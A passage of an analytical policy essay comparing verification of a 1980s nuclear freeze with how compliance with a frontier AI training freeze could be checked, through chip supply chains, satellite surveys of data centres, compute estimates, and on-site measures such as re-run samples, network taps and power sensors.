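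This is a reasonable defence of the name, and Stone may have been right about the politics. It does not rescue the argument about verification, because every exception gives a cheat a legal explanation for something that would otherwise have been proof of a violation:

- **Replacement missiles.** The permitted spare parts included guidance components and computers, according to the National Academies. The factories making them would stay open, and inspectors would have to tell a replacement computer from a better one.
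- **Tritium.** Fainberg thought that satellites could confirm the shutdown of a military reactor, and that inspectors would only give senators like Jesse Helms "a warmer feeling". But a reactor that makes tritium still gives off heat, and it can also make plutonium. If one stayed open, the inspectors would be necessary.
- **Naval fuel.** An enrichment plant could go on making weapons-grade uranium for submarines. Fainberg considered this the most serious of the institutional problems with a cutoff. He suggested that navies might live off existing stocks for a very long time, which would avoid the exception. Weaker fuel was another possibility. One rough guess at the hearing was that a Trident submarine meant to run nine years without refuelling might manage seven on uranium enriched to only 20 percent.
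- **Conventional cruise missiles.** If these stayed legal, a cruise missile leaving a factory would prove nothing. Paine's outline therefore suggested that the two sides could ban long-range conventional ones as well, or keep them to ships that clearly had no nuclear role. A total ban would have restored the simple rule, but only by extending a nuclear freeze to non-nuclear weapons that both navies wanted.

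Other parts of the outline were much like SALT II. They allowed a new bomber only if the total payload of the bomber force did not increase, so analysts would have had to estimate payloads. They allowed a small annual quota of missile firings, and they judged new missiles by how far they departed from an agreed baseline, the kind of comparison that the two governments had failed to settle for the SS-25.

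If exceptions like these cut the chance of detecting each step from 30 percent to 15 percent, the chance of catching a cheat over four steps would fall from 76 percent to 48 percent. The real effect would depend on the exception, and inspectors could make up for some of it. One exception in the INF Treaty created a lot of work for inspectors. The treaty let Votkinsk keep assembling the SS-25, so the Americans needed a permanent post and an X-ray machine there to check that no SS-20s were leaving. If the treaty had barred the plant from assembling any missiles at all, a single missile leaving the gate would have been enough to show a violation.

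Paine's timetable created another, temporary exception. His outline would have banned nuclear tests and the flight testing of new missiles immediately. But the limits on production would have taken effect between 1984 and 1988, and submarine missile deployments could have continued until as late as 1988. For up to five years, some Soviet factories could have legally kept making missiles and warheads, and analysts would have had to count what they made.

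## Checking an AI freeze from outside: chips, data centres and large training runs

A freeze on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time, would also allow some work that looks much like the work it bans. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights in a training run, a long calculation that adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both use the same specialised chips, thousands at a time, in buildings called data centres.

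Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, counted in operations such as a single multiplication. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, so people who want a limit usually set it in operations.

### What the proposals would stop

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reprints it with 1,224 signatures. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, so the letter contains nothing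 to verify. Supporters of the nuclear freeze had claimed that existing satellites and sensors could do most of the verification, whereas these employees said that the tools they needed did not exist.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and then called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five elements for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

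According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A rival watching Anthropic's data centres would probably have noticed neither step, because the chips can serve customers or run experiments during a delay, and nobody can see from outside what a model is working on.

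The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it, has proposed a true freeze. Its draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Developers could keep training existing models, but only up to 10²³ operations.

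| Proposal | Larger training runs | Chip production | Research | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2026 | No halt; asks for tools to slow progress later | Not mentioned | No halt; same request | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Slower, but no halt | No halt; export controls stay | A wait before new models can help with it | Allowed, with risk assessments and testing |
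| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025 | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Continues, with every new AI chip tracked | Ban on work towards more capable general AI | Existing models stay in use |

How much an outsider could check depends heavily on which of these activities stops. A large training run needs a great deal of hardware and electricity, and chip production depends on a few factories. Research leaves much less to see, because it consists largely of people thinking and running small experiments. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check it. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its staff are using one it has kept private.

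A ban on training that still allows inference would also be hard to check by satellite, because a data centre looks much the same from the air whether it is doing training or inference. Satellites can help find undeclared data centres, but checking a declared one requires learning what its chips are computing.

### Chip factories and their suppliers

American intelligence listed 49 Soviet plants for "missile materiel", but advanced AI chips come from far fewer places. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips. One company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory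 that AI chips need.

This makes a secret supply chain much harder to build than a secret centrifuge plant. The Soviets could make their own centrifuges without outsiders noticing, but only one company sells extreme-ultraviolet machines. China is the main exception, since it has begun making notable AI chips of its own, and its suppliers would have little reason to share their records with Washington.

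However, AI chips could not be counted by watching the factories from outside. A chip is small, mobile and usually inside something else, so it fails every part of the test for easy monitoring that the Heritage Foundation quoted. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Satellite images would show only lorries leaving the plant, although someone holding an AI chip can recognise it by its large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices.

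Verifiers would have to work from sales records instead. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of them from chip designers, server makers and distributors, then comparing them with what each data centre declared. They expect that even a classified government project will have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That is probably true of projects that began before anyone expected a treaty.

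The records would also favour the United States, which can demand them from Nvidia and has close relations with the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based. A Chinese official who suspected a secret American project would have to trust paperwork from American companies. Soviet secrecy gave Moscow the advantage in hiding things in the 1980s, but the United States might well have that advantage with chips.

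If tracking production proved impossible, the draft's fallback is a ban on all new AI chips. Any AI chip leaving a factory would then be a violation, which is easier to judge than compliance with a quota. Inspectors would still have to confirm that factories were making only other kinds of chip.

### Measuring data centres from above

Chips are easier to find once a data centre is running thousands of them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has produced the most detailed public survey of frontier data centres. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the institute built its database from satellite images, permits and other open sources.

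According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: large cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators along its sides, and an electrical substation nearby. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables coming out remain visible. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Counting fans requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

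The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, size and number of fans, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers. It then divides that figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, to estimate the number of chips. At a Google data centre in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

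Power use at other sites has been harder to estimate. Six methods of estimating the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, produced figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Where Epoch AI had a reference value, the cooling model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned it on the same data. A further analysis suggested that 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site they put at 400 megawatts could be anywhere from about 290 to 560. Such estimates are too imprecise to enforce anything like SALT II's 5 percent rule, but precise enough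 to show that a large data centre exists where nobody has declared one.

Outsiders would usually get some warning of a new site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over one year to about 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Outsiders would get much less warning if a government moved chips into a building that already had the power and cooling.

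Finding a site is harder than measuring it. Epoch AI often starts from company announcements, news reports or permits. It learned from the New York Times about Amazon's data centres in one Mississippi county, then searched the area for buildings that looked like Amazon's. The developers of a secret project would not announce it, and many governments don't publish permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

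As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, though in November Epoch published a study of a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in China. It warns that sites below 100 megawatts can be missed. Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, yet one such building can house tens of thousands of chips.

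Intelligence agencies should do better because they have better satellites and other sources. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That many H100s need about 14 megawatts, including cooling, which is a seventh of the size at which Epoch AI starts to worry about missing data centres. The claim is plausible, but it is a judgement that has not been based on measurement.

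Electricity use can also reveal a data centre. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. A better disguise might be an aluminium smelter, which uses a comparable amount of power and already has the lines. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter.

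### How many chips and megawatts a run needs

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.
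- Dividing 10²⁷ by that gives about 290,000 chips.
- Each chip draws 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the site needs about 400 megawatts.

That is nearly three of the Abilene buildings. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs a hundredth as much, about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and could fit in an ordinary-looking building with an unremarkable electricity supply. The larger run resembles a plutonium reactor, whose waste heat makes it detectable, while the smaller one is more like a secret centrifuge plant.

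The same training run needs fewer chips if the chips are newer. Nvidia's B200, which companies began installing in large numbers in 2025, does about 2.5 times as many operations a second as the H100 and draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed again. Scher and colleagues assume that developers can use half of a chip's peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic.

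| Chip and assumptions | 10²⁷ operations in 100 days | 10²⁵ operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent of peak speed | 290,000 chips, 400 megawatts | 2,900 chips, 4 megawatts |
| B200, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent of peak speed | 116,000 chips, 280 megawatts | 1,160 chips, 2.8 megawatts |
| B200, 8-bit numbers, 50 percent of peak speed | 46,000 chips, 110 megawatts | 460 chips, 1.1 megawatts |

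The 10²⁷ run is now close to the size that Epoch AI can miss, on the most favourable assumptions. A developer could reduce the hardware and power needed further by spreading the run over a year, which would take only about 12,700 B200s and 30 megawatts. A public survey might miss an operation of that size, though an intelligence agency might still find it.

Satellites are no help at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Nvidia sells a single-rack server with 72 B200s, which on the same assumptions would reach the limit in about 64 days. Scher and colleagues accept this. They rate satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and useless at 100, although 100 H100s could reach the limit in about 117 days. For small clusters, they would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market.

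They would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. They concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

Better training methods would also shrink the data centres that satellites need to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the 400-megawatt site would shrink to 5 megawatts. A freeze that relied on satellites would therefore need to slow research too, or keep lowering its limit until it covered training runs that satellites cannot detect.

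### Nobody knows where all the chips are

Even a complete list of large data centres would not show how many chips a government had kept off it. Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips or a full record of where they are. Epoch AI estimates total AI compute from chip sales, and its confidence interval for the share at sites outside its database is 21 to 70 percent. Most of this compute is probably not secret, because the database mainly covers large sites that opened in 2024 or later. But an analyst could not tell from the totals alone how much was hidden and how much had simply not been listed.

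Smuggling makes the chip count less reliable. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s. A 10²⁷ run needs 290,000 chips, so the low estimate is about a third of the chips needed for one run, and the high estimate is enough for three runs at once.

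Those chips are presumably scattered among many buyers. To use them for one very large run, someone would have to gather them at a site with hundreds of megawatts of power or link several sites with fast connections. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting at least the single large site. But 3 percent of the chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, even if the low estimate of their number is right.

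On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny the smuggling, so the admission is good evidence that it happens. It does not narrow the tenfold range, because a company can know how many chips it has sold without knowing where they ended up.

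A developer can also use chips without owning or moving them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

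The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Satellites cannot enforce the rule, because they might show every data centre in Malaysia without revealing that a company in another country was renting the chips. Epoch AI admits that it often cannot tell who is using a site it has otherwise measured well. Regulators need the cloud company's customer records, but customers can hide behind intermediaries. The draft treaty would deal with this better, at least among its members, because inspectors would monitor the chips wherever they were and whoever rented them.

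This evidence comes from export controls, which China never agreed to, so it does not show that Beijing would cheat on a freeze it had signed. But a freeze would require China to declare its chips, and the smuggled ones would be the most awkward to list because they could expose their suppliers. Amodei wants talks with China and tighter controls at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip-control bills that he supports. Tighter controls could slow Chinese developers, but they would also encourage buyers to use channels that leave none of the records verifiers would later need.

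An unknown number of hidden chips could matter more than an unknown amount of Soviet fissile material did. A few hundred extra warheads arguably changed little in an arsenal as large as the Soviet one. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from AI depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total, because a single successful training run might be enough. If they are right, a verifier could account for 99 percent of the world's chips and still miss enough for a dangerous run.

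The gap would shrink with time, though. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose its value much faster than hidden plutonium. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the chips missing at the start would gradually wear out without being replaced. The risk would be greatest in the first few years, while the hidden chips still worked, because a large enough stock could finish a training run in only 100 days.

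## Checking an AI freeze from inside, and what would escape

An inspector walking through a data centre would learn little about whether its operator was obeying a freeze, because the same chips can serve users or train a banned model. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, one of the first detailed inspection schemes for AI, that harmless and dangerous training runs need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. Operators will not want inspectors to see that code or data, because both, along with the model weights, would be worth a great deal to a rival, and because the same machines handle customers' private messages.

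*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into two tasks, confirming that the chips did the work the operator declared and confirming that they did nothing else. It describes methods that use the chips themselves, devices attached to them, and the people who work with them. Baker and colleagues sketched a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expect that operators could get around the methods based on chips and devices until engineers have developed them much further. Methods that rely on people need less preparation.

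| Method | What it could show | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and re-run samples | That the declared training really produced the model | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted site does the re-running | Pilots under way |
| Network taps | Data that the declared work does not explain | Little, if inspectors receive only fingerprints of the data | Designs and an early pilot |
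| Power sensors | Work of an undeclared kind, or a large excess of it | When and how hard the chips were working | Laboratory tests |
| Reporting built into chips | What each chip ran | Possibly everything, if the chip has a back door | Some security features on sale; metering still in research |
| Resident inspectors | That the chips are present and intact, or switched off | The site's layout and equipment | Possible now |
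| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Anything the staff know | Possible now, with uncertain results |

### Re-running a sample of the work

Shavit's scheme relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies whatever part of the model's weights the chip is holding. The operator stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash.
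2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. The operator produces a transcript to explain each hash, and a trusted computer repeats parts of the run to confirm that the transcript leads to those weights.

Inspectors can learn from a transcript that passes how much compute the run used and what data went into it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they test only samples. The results may not match exactly, because the same calculation can give slightly different answers even on the same type of chip. The test has to allow for those differences and still reject a forged transcript.

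Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s and secretly carries out 10²⁵ operations of banned training in 30 days. On Shavit's assumptions about speed, that takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9 percent. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, a chip in the banned run has a 95 percent chance of holding at least one incriminating hash by the end. Inspecting one chip at random therefore has a 3.7 percent chance of exposing the run, and inspecting 62 raises the chance to 90 percent.

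Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching a run of this size would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching smaller runs takes more inspections, so the same method would need about 2,300 inspectors at the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

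The scheme also needs chips with suitable security hardware, which many older chips lack. Climate modellers and other scientists use the same chips, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training an AI model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt until someone found a method.

Neither the United States nor China would hand over its companies' code to be re-run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested running the tests in a special data centre that both sides had checked, without revealing the underlying data. It estimated that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

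Engineers have started building and testing these checks. The hardware company Amodo reported in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it was building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with taps on the network and a system for repeating the work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures. Both companies have an interest in making the technology look promising, so the team's published failures will probably be better evidence than the companies' descriptions.

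### Watching the cables and the electricity

Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, while chips that are only running a finished model need to communicate much less. A device on the cables between chips could therefore check for traffic that the declared work does not explain. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some versions of this device to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

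*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a tap on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a trusted site for checking. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random picks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

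The design also avoids a problem in other schemes, where each government would suspect any processor the other had supplied. A passive splitter divides the light in an optical fibre, so the operator can see exactly what the device sends to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

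This tap is meant to keep the results of banned training from leaving the building unnoticed. It would not stop the training itself, and it works only if somebody also guards the other ways out. Even then, a model that never left could help with research on the site, and a researcher could remember what they learned from it after leaving.

Power sensors would monitor the chips' activity more directly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detection software learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

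At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. But one alarm is too few to estimate a rate from. Inspectors could also wait for many chips to raise an alarm together, since a large run uses thousands. However, Kimpson tested only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. A worse problem than false alarms is that if some training contaminated the recordings of permitted work, the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors can test the monitor on known training, but that did not expose every such failure, so they would also have to be sure that the recordings contained no training.

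Measuring the total amount of work is harder than recognising a pattern. The energy each operation uses depends on the format of the numbers, the data and the chip's settings, so an operator can do extra work and attribute the power it uses to energy-intensive declared work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule they tested hid at least 41 percent.

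Inspectors who could re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and impose further restrictions, could cut the bound to 5.9 percent. In a big data centre, that is still enough compute to hide a large training run. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time the original took, so one such run would use about 1.4 percent of the site's capacity. The pattern of the current might still reveal the run, which is a good reason to use both tests.

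### Trusting chips and people

If chips reported their own activity reliably, inspectors would need much less of this equipment. Some chips already have features that check their software at start-up or shield a calculation from the machine's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips and proofs of what a run did, were still in research and development.

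Suspicion of the manufacturer may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Beijing would have to believe that Nvidia's reporting system had no back door for American intelligence, and Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a capable adversary. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after the chip is sold, but AI chips last only a few years, so a better design could replace most of the old ones fairly quickly.

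Resident inspection requires no new technology. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests continuous inspection modelled on that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Inspectors living beside a data centre could count chips, examine seals and look for unexplained cables. They would learn about the site, but not necessarily about the models. They also could not tell what a chip was calculating, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could X-ray a missile.

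Inspectors can easily check that a data centre's chips are switched off. Barnett's last resort, if nobody trusts the monitoring, is to cut the power and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. Any activity would then be a violation, as at a closed missile factory. But customers would also lose the service, so the easiest freeze to verify would be one of the most expensive.

Past agreements give some idea of the staff required. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, says the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that who did the inspecting depended mostly on how many countries had joined an agreement. They recommended starting with bilateral inspection of AI companies and creating an international inspectorate later. Governments'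 willingness to accept verification may be a bigger obstacle than the number of inspectors needed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected governments to accept only less costly verification for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, though that could change as the risks became more pressing.

Whistleblowers can reveal what no sensor would detect, such as the purpose of a project. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent. But this is true only if they decide independently, and a government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. The Soviet Union kept its centrifuge programme secret for more than 30 years. Interviews are also less useful when the participants can lie well.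 They work better when a project needs well-known people. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret programme.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. It is encouraging that people from both countries could settle on a list of methods to study, although their governments have not agreed to let anyone use them.

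### What a ban on large runs would miss

Even perfect inspection of every large data centre would leave some kinds of progress unchecked.

Algorithm research is the most important activity that would escape inspection. A better training method may begin as an idea and a test on a few chips, and the draft treaty does not require clusters of 16 H100s or fewer to be in monitored facilities. Governments could keep track of researchers and interview them, but researchers can move to a country that refuses to take part. A government with no secret AI programme might also keep foreign inspectors out of its military laboratories to protect other secrets, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a secret AI programme.

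Existing models could also improve. The draft treaty lets developers continue training them with up to 10²³ operations, which 29 H100s could do in 100 days at the speed assumed earlier. A developer who used ten times the allowance would still need only 290. Such training can produce large gains. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

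Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 percent of the compute. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it would help a lagging country catch up more than it would help a country get ahead. It would therefore weaken a freeze meant to preserve the gap between two countries more than one meant to prevent more dangerous models.

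The weights are easy to copy. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A training run also produces many copies, because different chips hold the model and developers save intermediate versions. Inspectors could confirm that a missile was destroyed by watching it being cut up, but watching someone delete a file accounts for only that copy, and nobody has a way to prove that every copy is gone.

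That matters more because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run one copy. Once somebody has trained a banned model, inspectors would have to look for very small clusters, which is much harder than finding the original training run. Barnett concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing the training.

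A company could also use a new model for its own research without releasing it. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model helps to build the next one, which would depend on checking for such use. One useful claim that engineers might learn to verify, according to Amodo, is that the model a company runs for internal research is a particular one that has passed agreed tests. But a company could ask the approved model forbidden research questions, so inspectors might also need to know something about the questions.

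### How fast the banned run shrinks

Unless research stopped too, the power needed to match the 400-megawatt run described earlier would keep falling. If the compute needed for the same ability fell threefold each year, a matching run would need a twenty-seventh as much power after three years, or about 15 megawatts. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had about 1,037 megawatts available for computing in November, so the run would go from taking a large part of such a site to taking less than 2 percent of it.

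Threefold is now at the low end of the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months, a 6.3-fold increase each year. Ho's best guess is about ten times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. The highest is 60 times, the main estimate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

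| Yearly fall in compute needed | Power after three years | H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 megawatts | 290,000 |
| Twofold | 50 megawatts | 36,000 |
| Threefold | 15 megawatts | 10,700 |
| 6.3-fold | 1.6 megawatts | 1,100 |
| Tenfold | 0.4 megawatts | 290 |
| Sixtyfold | 2 kilowatts | 1 or 2 |

The last row shows why extrapolating these rates requires care. The sixtyfold figure comes from weighted comparisons of earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute. The method has few data points, and models that do well on a benchmark may do less well on other tasks. Some of the later models may also have learned from the outputs of earlier ones.

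A more basic reason to doubt the table is that all the estimates come from years when developers were also building much larger models, and some improvements save more compute in a large run than in a small one. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained older and newer designs at several sizes. According to Ho's account of the results, the modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an old one at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The improvements that reduce the compute needed for a banned run may therefore save less as the run gets smaller.

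*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects using the same research. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for all but a factor of about 2.6 of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The remaining factor amounts to about 9 percent a year. If only this part continued during a freeze, the 400-megawatt run would still need about 310 megawatts after three years, and satellites could still find it.

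That is probably too reassuring. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so the researchers extrapolated by a factor of 100,000 to reach 10²³, and they did not test better data or later stages of training. Ho thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Developers could keep improving data during a freeze without large training runs. So a ban on large runs would probably slow efficiency gains, but the evidence does not show by how much.

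In Shavit's scheme, the number of chips to inspect is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the training run that inspectors must detect. If that size fell by two-thirds each year, the work would grow 27-fold in three years. The number of inspectors needed would rise from 232 to more than 6,000, even if the stock of chips stayed the same. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a warhead did not fall at that rate.

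### Would a small violation matter?

Freeze supporters in the 1980s could tolerate a few hundred secret Soviet warheads because the arsenals were already large. None of those warheads would have helped build the next one. AI may be different, because a better model can help with the research that produces its successor.

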